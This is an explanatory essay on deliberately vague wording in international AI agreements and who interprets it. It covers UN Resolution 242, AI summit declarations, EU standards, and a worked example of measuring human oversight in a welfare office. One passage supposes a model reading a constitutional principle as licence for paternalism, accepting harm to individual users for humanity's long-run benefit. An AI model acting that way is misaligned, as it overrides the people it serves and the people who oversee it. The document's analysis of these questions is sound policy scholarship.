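# Deliberately vague terms in international AI agreements, and who decides what they require

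## What is constructive ambiguity, and who fills the gaps it leaves?

Constructive ambiguity is deliberately unclear wording that lets parties who disagree sign the same text. Diplomats have long used it in ceasefires, border settlements and trade deals. Governments negotiating over artificial intelligence also rely on vague terms such as "trustworthy", "safe" and "human oversight", though the vagueness is not always deliberate. When a company has to build a product, or an official has to approve one, somebody must decide what "trustworthy" requires. Interpretive power is the practical ability to make that decision, regardless of who has the formal authority. It often belongs to people who took no part in the negotiation, such as the members of a technical committee or a company's own staff.

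Writers usually trace the phrase "constructive ambiguity" to Henry Kissinger, who became US national security adviser in 1969 and secretary of state in 1973. *Constructive Ambiguity* (Shur-Ofry and Tur-Sinai, 2015), a law article about contracts, says only that he is "often credited" with it. James Sebenius, a Harvard professor who co-wrote *Kissinger the Negotiator*, defines the term on the Nixon Foundation's podcast page about the book as wording an agreement so that people can go ahead in ways they would like but cannot openly state, often because of domestic politics. His example is the communiqué that the United States and China issued in February 1972. In it, the United States acknowledged that Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait believed in one China, but did not endorse either government's claim to be that China.

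Constructive ambiguity is much older than its name, and so are complaints about it. Pehar (2005), in *Diplomatic Ambiguity*, cites François de Callières, who warned in the eighteenth century that obscure treaty terms give a pretext to anyone who wants to restart a war. Kissinger, before entering government, also wrote that Soviet ambiguity eroded the line between war and peace and made the West hesitate.

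### Resolution 242

In June 1967 Israel fought Egypt, Jordan and Syria and took Sinai, Gaza, the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Golan Heights. On 22 November the UN Security Council unanimously adopted a British draft on how to make peace, *Resolution 242* (1967). One of its principles, in the English text, is "Withdrawal of Israel armed forces from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English has neither "the" nor "all" before "territories". The French version has "des territoires occupés". After *retrait* (withdrawal), *des* combines *de* and *les*, so the phrase means "from the occupied territories". "From some occupied territories" would be *de territoires occupés*.

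Each side could therefore accept the text under its own reading. Israel could claim that the English text set no extent for the withdrawal, and that the "secure and recognized boundaries" in the next clause were still to be negotiated. The Arab states could point to the French text and to the preamble, which rules out acquiring territory by war. Defenders of the Israeli reading argue that the delegates negotiated in English, while defenders of the Arab reading argue that both languages have equal authority.

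The UN Security Council's record of its *1382nd Meeting* (1967) shows that delegates disagreed openly about the draft's meaning. Before the vote, India's delegate said India understood it to mean "all the territories", and repeated the phrase for emphasis. France's delegate said the French text left no room for ambiguity. Abba Eban, for Israel, replied that the negotiators had discussed India's wording at length and had left it out "deliberately and not accidentally", to avoid prejudicing anyone's bargaining position. Lord Caradon, the British sponsor, called the wording clear and added that "each delegation rightly speaks only for itself".

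The resolution provided for a special representative to talk to the parties but gave nobody the power to rule on the clause. The Swedish diplomat Gunnar Jarring took the role, and his mission ended in 1973 without a result. Egypt got Sinai back through a separate treaty in 1979, and lawyers still argue about what the clause means for the West Bank. Pehar cites the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who wrote about the 1993 Oslo accord that purposeful ambiguities favour the stronger party because it is better placed to resolve them its own way. Pehar thinks this is a poor general theory of ambiguity, but it seems about right for a clause that nobody has the power to rule on, because Israel held the land during the dispute and could wait.

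### Four ways for a word to be unclear

"Territories" without its article is ambiguous in the strict sense, because it has separate readings and accepting one means rejecting the other. "AI security" is ambiguous in the same way. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that some people use it for protecting AI systems against cyberattack and others for the effects of advanced AI on national security. Two ministries could sign a pledge on "AI security" and spend the money on entirely different things. The parties could remove the ambiguity with a one-sentence definition if they wanted to.

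A term is vague when readers agree on what it means but cannot say exactly where it stops applying. Some companies train their models on a list of written principles, a method known as constitutional AI, and one such principle favours responses that are "less risky for humanity in the long run". It leaves open how much less risky a response must be, and how much harm to the person asking is acceptable in exchange. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a model could take the principle as permission for paternalism, accepting harm to individual users now for humanity's sake later. The usual remedy for vagueness is a threshold, which somebody has to choose. Shur-Ofry and Tur-Sinai report that courts often do not separate vague terms from ambiguous ones.

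A general term has a clear enough meaning but leaves out the detail. "Human oversight" clearly covers both a doctor who confirms every diagnosis and an engineer who can switch a system off remotely. The term does not specify who oversees, when, or with what authority, so a later author can add those details without contradicting anyone who signed.

Other terms stay in dispute however carefully anyone defines them, because the parties disagree about the value itself. "Human-centric AI" may be one. One government may take it to mean protecting the individual against the state, and another may take it to mean spreading AI's benefits across the population. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), a study of documents from supranational bodies, found that "trustworthy" and "human-centric" often stand for different value commitments. It proposes a shared formal vocabulary and an open statement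 of the underlying values. These would help officials compare documents and see where the parties disagree, but would not resolve the disagreement.

Most of the important terms in AI policy are unclear in several ways at once. "Trustworthy" is general, it is vague in borderline cases, and people dispute its central meaning. The kind of unclearness affects who can sensibly decide what a term requires. An engineer can set an acceptable error rate once people agree on what the limit is meant to protect, but if they disagree about that, setting the rate means taking a side.

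### Why negotiators leave words open

Vague treaties are less common than their reputation suggests. Koremenos (2012), in *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy*, rated only 17% of a random sample of international agreements as somewhat or very vague. The share was 2% for economic agreements and 39% for human rights agreements. Many AI declarations borrow the language of human rights, so their open wording fits an older pattern. Koremenos also reports a standard argument from law and economics that imprecise agreements usually delegate more, because the parties write less and appoint someone to settle the rest. In Resolution 242, the wording was left vague but no one was appointed to settle what it required.

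The most obvious reason to leave a term vague is that the parties disagree. In November 2002 the Security Council voted unanimously for Resolution 1441, which found Iraq in "material breach" of earlier resolutions, and within months its members were disputing whether it authorised war. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Byers, 2004) treats the ambiguity as intentional. A follow-up article, *Still agreeing to disagree* (2021), lists techniques for creating ambiguity in such resolutions, including imprecision, redundancy and contradiction. A government may also want vague terms even when it isn't seeking a compromise. According to *Framing AI at the UN* (2026), a policy brief from a research centre at the University of Lodz, China tries to keep UN discussion of AI to vague principles and non-binding rules, and away from legal commitments, surveillance and data governance.

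Negotiators may also not know what they are regulating. The political scientists Tørstad and Wiborg modelled national pledges under the Paris climate agreement and divided a pledge's ambiguity into two parts. A government chooses the strategic part, while the structural part comes from not knowing what it will be able to deliver. In their model, structural ambiguity makes governments promise less because they fear the embarrassment of missing a target. AI negotiators face a lot of structural uncertainty, and general wording is one way to deal with it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for example, is about 350 words long and remained usable through five decades of new chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, by contrast, runs to more than 200 pages, and its members had to amend its lists of chemicals to add the nerve agents known as novichok.

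Shur-Ofry and Tur-Sinai find the same advantage in private contracts. Open terms spare the parties from negotiating over unlikely events, and they work best in deals that are long, depend on continued cooperation and concern an uncertain market. AI fits that description well. But Shur-Ofry and Tur-Sinai say open terms should concern the periphery of a deal, and they consider ambiguity about its core generally unwarranted. In an agreement on AI safety, few terms, if any, are closer to the core than "safe".

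The remaining motive, the one in Sebenius's definition, is domestic politics. A minister at a summit needs a text to bring home, so a vague paragraph that everyone can sign now is more useful than a precise one that needs another year. In *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive*, Fischhendler (2008) used the water agreement between Israel and Jordan to study how wording that helps close a negotiation can do damage once officials have to manage the resource. Fischhendler noted in another article that year that many such agreements are ambiguous about how much water to deliver in a crisis, when the parties most need to know.

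### Which texts bind, and who reads them

The legal weight of an open word depends on the kind of text around it.

| Kind of text | Who adopts it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Governments, often at a summit | Nobody in law |
| Recommendation | Member states of an international organisation, such as the OECD or UNESCO | Nobody in law |
| Treaty | States that sign and ratify it | Those states |
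| EU regulation | The European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit | Companies, authorities and individuals across the EU, directly |
| Technical standard | A committee of a standards body | Nobody, until a law or a contract gives it force |
| Company commitment | The company | As a rule nobody; the company can rewrite it |

Declarations, recommendations and voluntary commitments are soft law, which guides conduct without legally binding anyone. Soft law dominates international AI governance. *Shaping the Future of AI* (K4DD, 2025), a briefing from a British research programme, says that soft-law texts are quick to agree and attract more signatories because they have no built-in consequences for those who ignore them. The philosopher Floridi, in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, argues that there are now too many such principles and advisory bodies, with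 no binding authority and no ranking among them.

In *Consensus and legitimation in global AI regulations*, Qiu and Cheng (2026) used software to find words that appear more often in 47 AI governance texts, most of them soft law or industry standards, than in ordinary American English. The texts converged on safety, human-centredness and fairness. Qiu and Cheng call much of this agreement superficial and partly blame grammar. Drafters often turn verbs into nouns, and a sentence can use a noun such as "oversight" without naming who oversees. Researchers can detect this habit by counting words, but they cannot tell from the counts whether a drafter intended it.

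Governments can fill the gap themselves by renegotiating, but this is slow and reopens the original dispute. More often they leave it to a regulator, which issues guidance and decides whom to pursue, or to the courts, which decide when someone sues. The division of authority between regulators and courts can change even when the text stays the same. From 1984 until the Supreme Court abandoned the rule in 2024, American judges followed *Chevron* deference, which required them to accept the responsible agency's reading of a genuinely ambiguous statute if that reading was reasonable. Judges now resolve the ambiguity themselves, which matters for any agency that hopes to apply an older statute to AI, as LawAI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* discusses.

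Standards bodies are usually private organisations whose committees write technical standards by consensus. The main international committee for AI, SC 42, belongs jointly to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). According to K4DD, it has 60 participating countries with one vote each, represented by national standards institutes rather than foreign ministries. Auditors later check a product or an organisation against a requirement, and in doing so they judge what counts as enough evidence.

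Companies are usually the first to interpret a vague term, because they have products to release. Under soft law, their interpretation may be the only one that ever takes effect. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* argues that American law has developed many ways to keep different interpreters of a vague rule consistent with one another, and that research on training models from written principles has mostly ignored them.

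The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a law, not a treaty, but it belongs with the international texts because twenty-seven governments negotiated it in the Council and its drafters adopted terms already used in non-binding documents. These terms include "trustworthy" and "human oversight", and the earlier documents include guidelines an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. The Act gave the terms legal force. Companies can be fined for violations, so they need to know what they must do to comply, and the Act leaves much of the technical detail to European standards committees. The committees work to formal requests from the Commission and publish drafts and timetables, so it is easier to follow how a term becomes a requirement in Europe than anywhere else.

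## Which AI texts leave their key words open, and was it deliberate?

In May 2019, ministers from the OECD's mostly wealthy member states adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. Governments have since added a UNESCO recommendation, a G7 code, a UN resolution and several summit declarations. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi has 89 endorsers. Nine governments and nine AI companies signed the newest text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), on 9 November, according to its signatory list.

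| Text | Open words | Definition in the text | Who joined and who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation (2019, revised 2024) | "trustworthy AI" | None, but five principles describe it | 47 adherents in 2024, including the EU. China is not one, but backed a version at the G20 |
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | "human oversight" | Partial: includes public oversight as well as oversight by individuals | All 193 member states. The United States was not a member then |
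| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct (October 2023) | "safe, secure, and trustworthy" | None, but eleven actions for developers | The G7 |
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | "safe", "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" | None | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU |
| UN General Assembly resolution 78/265 (March 2024) | "safe, secure and trustworthy" | Yes, in other open words | All members, without a vote |
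| Paris summit statement (February 2025) | "ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" | None | About 60 countries, including China and India. The US and UK declined |
| New Delhi declaration (February 2026) | "secure, trustworthy and robust" | None | 87 countries, including the US, UK, China and Russia, and two organisations |
| Paris declaration (November 2026) | "safe, secure, useful" | None | Nine governments and nine companies. The US, China, Google and Meta are absent |

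Drafters have taken much more care to define the technology than the qualities they want it to have. The OECD's members defined "AI system" in 2019. Interoperable Europe's *OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records that they revised the definition in November 2023. They have never defined "trustworthy". The Bletchley Declaration describes "frontier AI", meaning the most capable models, at length but has no comparable description of "safe".

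The General Assembly's resolution defines its key phrase, "safe, secure and trustworthy", as covering systems that are human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive and responsible, among other things. A developer who wanted to know whether a model was "safe" would first have to find out what "ethical" and "responsible" require.

Some texts contain firmer language. UNESCO's members, including China, agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that people should not, as a rule, hand life-and-death decisions to machines. But the text doesn't define "mass surveillance", so a government can claim that its own programme doesn't qualify. The OECD also made its text more specific in 2024. *Evolving with innovation*, its account of the update, describes a stronger focus on safety, privacy and the integrity of information. Members replaced "capacity for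 human determination" with "human agency and oversight", and added that people should be able to override, repair or switch off a system that risks causing "undue harm". An engineer can build an off switch from that wording, but someone still has to decide what harm is "undue".

Several texts also specify who will decide what their terms require. At Bletchley, governments reserved the right to classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The G7 allowed each jurisdiction to implement the Hiroshima code in its own way. The signatories of the November 2026 declaration promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. If a country's authorities have neither established nor recognised any, companies there have no standards to comply with under the declaration.

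The UN avoided negotiating the wording of a text at its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Delegations from 163 countries attended the meeting in Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The two chairs then issued a summary under their own names, and because no delegation had to sign it, none had to object. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the summary's four areas of "emerging convergence", the first of which is that AI holds great promise if people weigh the opportunities against the risks.

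### Who stayed out

The clearest refusals to sign came from the United States and Britain at the Paris summit in February 2025. The US vice-president, J. D. Vance, warned in a speech there that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The British government said the summit statement lacked "practical clarity" about global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. Diplomats normally use open wording to get more countries to sign, but by Britain's account it was one reason Britain did not.

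A year later both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not contain the words "safe", "safety" or "oversight". Its section on trust recognises "industry-led voluntary measures", and the word "voluntary" appears ten times in about three pages. The drafters may have been vague about what trustworthy AI is, but they made it clear that the declaration did not require anyone to act.

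The November 2026 declaration is more specific than its predecessors. It covers loss of control and "model misalignment" (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), and developers commit to mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use. Britain signed it, but the United States and China did not. The three summits so far fit a pattern in which firmer wording gets fewer signatures. They are too few to establish it, since each host invites different people and a country that is not listed may not have refused to sign. Even this text disappointed campaigners. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth.

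### Two studies of the wording

Qiu and Cheng took most of their 47 documents from a catalogue kept by Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, and left out the EU AI Act because of its length. They searched for nine safety-related words and found 2,410 uses. "Security" appeared in 38 of the documents and "safety" in 36. The word most strongly associated with "safety" was "function", while for "security" it was "national". A reader may therefore miss that "safe and secure" contains two promises, one about whether a machine works properly and another about the interests of the state.

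They also found that most documents describe human oversight only in general terms. The 2019 guidelines from the EU's expert group allow the amount of oversight to vary with the application and the risk, and come with a self-assessment questionnaire for organisations. In practice, whoever runs the system decides how much oversight to have. Another document in the collection, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE, describes intelligent systems as able to work "with or without limited human intervention", which is hard to reconcile with the other texts' demand for human control.

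Qiu and Cheng base their argument about grammar on the finding that the nouns "protection" and "prevention" are far more common than the verbs "protect" and "prevent". They think the nouns make protection look like something governments have already agreed on rather than a job somebody still has to do, and that this ambiguity weakens enforcement.

But the count is weaker evidence than it first appears. The words that most often accompany "protection" are "data", "privacy", "personal" and "consumer", and "data protection" is the name of a branch of law. Legal writing also tends to use many nouns, whatever the subject. Qiu and Cheng compared the AI texts with general American English rather than with other legal texts, such as fisheries treaties, so they may have found a habit of legal drafting that has little to do with AI.

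*What Does AI Success Look Like?* covers only 13 documents, eight of them from EU bodies. A legal researcher read six closely and identified 75 concepts, 18 of which appeared in all six. The team used software to group the sentences of all 13 documents into topics, and two of its members labelled the results. There were 100 topics in the EU documents and 58 in the others, with 26 in common.

The researchers measured which topics the documents share, but did not separately measure what each institution means by "trustworthy". Their conclusion that institutions use the "same terminology" for "different values" is therefore an interpretation, though a plausible one given how little the topics overlap. Their evidence of change over time is stronger. The word "trustworthy" stayed in use throughout, but the early EU documents concentrate on ethical principles, while the later ones are about compliance,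 risk classification and enforcement. Accountability was central for the expert group and is less prominent in the AI Act and the documents around it.

### How to tell design from accident

The best evidence that drafters were vague on purpose would be an earlier draft with a definition that negotiators later removed, a delegation's refusal to accept a threshold, or an account by someone who took part in the negotiations. There can also be evidence that the vagueness came from ignorance or haste. Drafters who don't know enough sometimes admit it, as UNESCO's did when they declined to define AI because any definition would have to change with the technology. Hurried drafters leave mistakes and inconsistencies. Without such evidence, it is hard to tell why a text is vague, because, as Floridi notes, a vague declaration looks the same whether powerful parties wanted it vague or the negotiators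 failed to agree.

Summit hosts rarely publish their drafts, unlike the Council of Europe, which released several versions of its AI treaty during the talks. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains one late draft of the New Delhi declaration. The EU Council's secretariat sent it to national officials on 10 February, nine days before the summit ended. The draft differs from the final text only in small language corrections. It already lacks the word "safety", so negotiators did not remove the word in the last hours of the summit. The secretariat labelled the draft "revised", and it is unclear what an earlier version contained.

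The November 2026 declaration looks more like the result of haste. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the leaders call for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The Dutch government's version, from the following day, also has "verification" at the end of that list. The difference is substantial, since verification means that somebody checks. The Canadian page also said the statement was still "being updated", and its list of signatories differs from the Dutch one. Officials were probably still circulating more than one version when the leaders signed. Somebody must have wanted the word in or out, but it is unclear from the two pages who.

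Governments' disagreements make it likely that they left "safe" or "trustworthy" vague on purpose in some cases, but none of this proves it. Even without those disagreements, nobody in 2019 could have written a good technical test for a trustworthy system.

### The red lines that disappeared

The evidence about the EU's expert group is much more direct. In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people from companies, universities and civil society to advise it on AI and write ethics guidelines. One was Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. On 8 April 2019, the day the Commission presented the guidelines, Metzinger called them "deliberately vague" in an article for the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* and described how they became that way.

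By Metzinger's account, he and the machine-learning specialist Urs Bergmann were responsible for drawing up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They worked with other members for months on a list that included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and AI systems that people can no longer understand or control. Then the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, asked whether they could take out the phrase "non-negotiable". Industry representatives and members who wanted a "positive vision" then insisted on removing the term "red lines" altogether. Metzinger wrote that three of the items vanished and that the group watered down the others, which became "critical concerns".

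Anyone can check part of this against the published guidelines, which contain no red lines. Their section on "critical concerns" discusses citizen scoring and autonomous weapons without prohibiting either. The new heading was already in the draft the group released for public comment in December 2018, so the change happened before outsiders could see it. The evidence for the conversations is Metzinger's own account. He had lost the argument and was angry about it, but he named the people involved and praised the guidelines as the best basis for discussion available anywhere, which makes his account more credible than a simple denunciation.

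Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, joined Metzinger in a 2020 article urging Europe to show more courage on AI ethics. Floridi, also a member, views the group's work more favourably. In his article, he presents it as soft law that succeeded, because the EU drew on it when writing the AI Act. His defence of the outcome does not contradict Metzinger's account of what happened in the group's meetings.

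In their next publication, in June 2019, eleven weeks after the guidelines, the same experts recommended that governments ban the mass scoring of individuals by AI. So if industry members had simply wanted to prevent any talk of bans, they failed quickly. Perhaps some of them thought that prohibitions belonged in advice to legislators and not in voluntary guidelines, or perhaps the public criticism had an effect. Either way, the episode is good evidence that the group had precise wording available and chose something looser. But this was a group of experts, and governments have other reasons for keeping a word open.

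### Are there too many principles?

Floridi calls the surplus of texts normative inflation. Just as each banknote buys less when a central bank issues currency faster than the economy grows, each new declaration influences behavior less when governments keep issuing them without any means of enforcement. Companies join in because taking part requires nothing of them and staying away looks bad, and then they change very little. Specialists become cynical, while the general public reasonably assumes that someone is in charge. Floridi considers this false reassurance worse than having no declarations, because it reduces the pressure for real rules.

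He does not object to all soft law. Some of it prepares the way for binding law, as decades of non-binding data protection principles did for the EU's data protection regulation, and some of it is a substitute. Floridi proposes four signs that a text is of the useful sort:

- a sunset or review clause
- a timeline towards a binding agreement
- duties for identifiable actors
- some form of monitoring or reporting

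Floridi finds none of these in the UNESCO or New Delhi texts, and judges that Bletchley and the February 2025 Paris statement are substitutes as well. The OECD's principles arguably pass, because the organisation already reviews its members' policies. He does not assess the November 2026 declaration, which would do better than most. Developers accept specific duties in it, and the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations, but it has no timeline and no route to a treaty.

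The verdict on UNESCO seems too harsh, since the Recommendation has a chapter on monitoring and evaluation. Floridi's evidence for declining credibility is also indirect. Some comes from psychological research on people who hear repeated warnings, such as tornado warnings, and see nothing happen. Some comes from the history of the technology industry from 2004 to 2019, when companies produced codes of conduct and ethics boards that changed little. But that period ended with a series of binding EU laws, so one could just as well conclude that failed promises helped make the case for legislation.

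The argument for having many texts is that countries have different problems. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) analyses 327 documents from the African Union, the G20 and two Asian and Pacific forums, ASEAN and APEC. All four bodies give priority to the same ten themes, but they use different tools. To deal with biased algorithms, for example, APEC favours regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision, while the African Union wants datasets that represent African cultures. Turobov and colleagues argue that different tools can achieve similar results, and that a single global model would suit few of these countries. Rules for formal corporations, for instance, would miss the 117 million workers in ASEAN's informal economy. *Pragmatic pluralism* also treats training and help from other governments as a form of enforcement that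 works by making compliance possible.

This is a good reason for having several sets of rules, but the study shows only agreement on topics, not results. Two forums can both list bias as a priority without reducing it equally, or at all. The African Union asserts sovereignty over data to prevent "digital colonialism", while APEC promotes cross-border data flows, and these look more like opposing policies than two ways to reach the same goal.

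Floridi accepts that unenforced principles can still be useful, because they give campaigners a vocabulary to use in court, but the cases he cites suggest that campaigners also need a binding law. The Netherlands had formally adopted AI ethics principles and still used SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud that treated nationality and postcode as signs of risk. A court in The Hague stopped it in 2020 for breaching the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty that does not mention AI.

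## How does a vague word become a requirement that can be checked?

Operationalization means turning a general word into requirements that someone can carry out and check. The people who have to comply often find it difficult. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) cites a survey by Kosenkov and colleagues of research on how software makers follow regulations. Of the 255 studies that reported a challenge, 96 named the abstractness of the rules. The work has five steps:

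1. Split the word into properties.
2. Choose what to measure or document for each property.
3. Set a threshold, or let the provider (the company that supplies the system) set it.
4. Choose the evidence and who examines it.
5. Attach a consequence.

Suppose a welfare office uses an AI system to decide benefit claims, and the law requires "human oversight". Lawyers, engineers and people who know the benefits system all have to help turn that phrase into something that can be checked. *MARLA* (2026), a proposal for organising this kind of work under the EU's AI Act, describes how engineers tend to design tests from what they know of the system while lawyers review the text separately. If every company does this in its own way, the results are hard to compare.

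The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC tell new committee officers in their training slides, *From Policy to Practice* (2026), that legislation sets "what goals to reach" and standards explain "how to reach goals". This division is hard to maintain, because whoever decides how to measure oversight, for example, also partly decides what counts as oversight.

### Splitting the word and choosing what to measure

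Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a method that social scientists use to measure disputed ideas such as democracy. They separate the broad idea, an explicit definition of it, and the instruments that produce the numbers. Their main example is measuring how much text a language model produces that demeans social groups. Somebody first has to choose the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and then list visible signs of demeaning text, such as comparing a group to an animal. The team then writes instructions for the people who will count those signs, and decides whether to hire linguists, members of the groups or cheaper online workers.

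If a colleague notices that the list leaves out common slurs, the problem is the definition, and more careful counting will not fix it. Wallach and colleagues want teams to write the definition down separately from the test so that people without technical training can argue about it. When a developer goes straight from the word to a test, the definition exists only inside the test, where few outsiders will find it.

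At this point, the welfare office has to decide what to leave out. It might split "human oversight" into two properties: the reviewer understands the system's decision, and the reviewer can overturn it. Both are sensible, but neither gives a claimant the chance to talk to a person.

A specification from VDE, Germany's association for electrical engineering, breaks five broad values down into questions with graded answers. Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022) wrote it, under the title *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, with experts from universities and from companies including Siemens, SAP and BASF. One of the values, accountability, is divided into three criteria: record-keeping over the system's life, liability (in practice, channels for feedback and information), and "responsible human oversight". Each criterion has several questions, with answers graded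 from A, the best, to G.

The five questions on oversight cover the expertise a user needs, the effort of understanding the system, the documentation and design of human control, the handover from machine to person, and whether people can see and change the settings behind a decision. Only the questions on human control and handover apply to a system in which a person can intervene in every decision. A developer who tests the handover across the full range of operation gets an A for it, while one who designs it well but never tests it gets a D. None of the questions covers how often the person catches a mistake. This is probably because an assessor can inspect documents and interfaces more easily than mistakes, but leaving mistakes out is still a decision about what oversight is for.

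Combining the grades also requires a judgement. Hauschke and Hildebrandt convert the letters to scores from 0 (A) to 6 (G), average them with equal weight for each criterion, and round the result. A product with an A for record-keeping, an A for liability and a G for human oversight therefore scores (0 + 0 + 6) ÷ 3 = 2, which is a C for accountability. A very bad answer to certain questions can fail a whole criterion, but a failed criterion cannot by itself fail the value it belongs to, such as accountability. Someone who thinks human oversight is indispensable would reject this method, and measurement could not settle the disagreement.

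The specification quotes the 2020 report that introduced the method, which warns that a "normative load runs through all four levels" and that nobody can simply deduce a lower level from a higher one. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) recommends that designers declare and justify their weights and measures in a standard format, so that oversight bodies can compare them across companies. In *Implementing AI ethics*, Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand (2025) extended the German method and tried it on a robot that surveys radiological hazards and on a face-swapping program. They concluded that developers must adapt it to each use. That makes sense for the robot, but it means that two products with the same grade may have been assessed on different questions.

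### Setting the threshold

Some industries have numerical limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of British nuclear regulation, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is "unacceptable" and a risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Developers of the most capable AI models mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards. These thresholds specify what a model can do, but not how likely or severe harm would be. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that no major AI framework has defined "acceptable risk" in measurable terms.

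One reason is that a single number cannot suit every use. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, point out that a rate of missed cases tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They want general standards to prescribe the kinds of test, and separate documents for each sector to supply the numbers, such as the minimum share of sick patients a hospital's triage system must identify. But sector experts may not agree on the numbers either. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) describes a general lack of scientific consensus on acceptable error rates and trade-offs.

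If nobody else has set a threshold, the provider sets it. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) favours robustness standards (robustness is how well a system copes with disturbances) with clear requirements that let providers select the disturbances, tests, measures and thresholds that suit their product. The provider usually knows the product best, but it also pays for the extra work if the threshold is strict, which is a good reason to involve someone else. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a survey in which 51 to 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds for intolerable risk.

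A threshold also determines who may suffer from the errors it allows. If the welfare office promises that at most 3% of its decisions will be wrong, it counts wrongly refusing a family rent money the same as wrongly paying a claimant. It could limit each error separately, but then it would have to decide how many wrongful payments to accept to prevent one wrongful refusal.

### Evidence, examiners and consequences

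Engineers normally call a test reproducible if another laboratory gets the same result. Many AI systems can give different answers to the same input, so Bisconti and Galisai redefine the term. Under their definition, a laboratory first takes a baseline measurement with the software version and the source of randomness fixed. It then varies the conditions in a controlled way and checks whether properties such as the error rate stay stable. This is a reasonable solution, though somebody still has to decide how much variation is safe.

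Evidence can also fail to address the requirement. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), which describes an assessment of a system that recognises emotions in faces, distinguishes certifying an organisation from certifying a product. A company can hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations manage AI, without having shown that any particular system meets the AI Act's requirements.

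Having an outside examiner assess an AI system takes time and money, but a provider that examines its own system has a reason to be lenient. The AI Act lets providers do their own assessments for most of the sensitive uses it lists, such as recruitment. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), only biometric systems on that list need an outside assessment.

The consequence determines how seriously anyone takes the earlier steps. Hauschke and Hildebrandt set no minimum grade, so a G has no consequence for a company unless a customer or an authority demands better. A legislator can attach a fine or a ban to the same grade, but that also means judging who bears the burden. If an authority switches off the welfare office's system after a failed test, claimants may wait months for a decision, but if it only fines the office, the system will keep giving some of them wrong decisions.

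### A person reviews everything, or a person catches most errors

A process requirement is a duty to have a procedure, a document or a responsible person. An outcome requirement is a duty to reach a stated result, such as an error rate below a limit. Schiff (2026) describes the usual trade-off between them in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*. Outcome requirements let companies choose their own solutions, but auditors may struggle to check them and companies may game them. Auditors can verify a process more easily, but a company may follow it only superficially.

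The two can also favour different designs. In the invented welfare office, the AI system decides 1,000 claims a day and gets 50 wrong. The office has two reviewers, who work seven hours each, or 50,400 seconds between them. They could review every claim, or only the 200 the system is least certain about. Assume that those 200 contain 35 of the 50 errors, and that reviewers catch more errors when they have more time per claim.

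| | Reviewers see every claim | Reviewers see the 200 least certain |
|---|---|---|
| Time per claim | About 50 seconds | About 250 seconds |
| Errors in the claims they see | 50 | 35 |
| Share of those errors they catch | 40% | 80% |
| Errors they catch | 20 | 28 |
| Errors that remain | 30 | 22 |

If the law requires that "a person reviews every decision", the office must choose the first design, and the reviewers miss more errors than they catch. If it requires that "a person catches most errors", only the second design complies, because the reviewers catch 28 of the 50. Under the second rule, the office could comply while 800 claimants a day get a decision no human has seen.

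The second design works only if the system tends to be uncertain about the claims that contain errors. If reviewers still catch 80% of the errors they see, the 200 claims would need to contain more than 25 errors for this design to catch more than a review of everything. A system that is often confidently wrong could fall short of that number, and the office would not find out from the reviewers' results alone.

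An auditor can check the first rule in an afternoon by comparing the log of reviews with the list of claims. To check the second, someone has to find out how many decisions were wrong by carefully deciding a sample of claims again. The sample must include claims that nobody reviewed. Only 15 of those 800 are wrong, so a random sample of 100 would contain about two errors, too few for a reliable estimate. The first rule leaves more errors, but the office and its auditor both have a reason to prefer it because it is easier to check.

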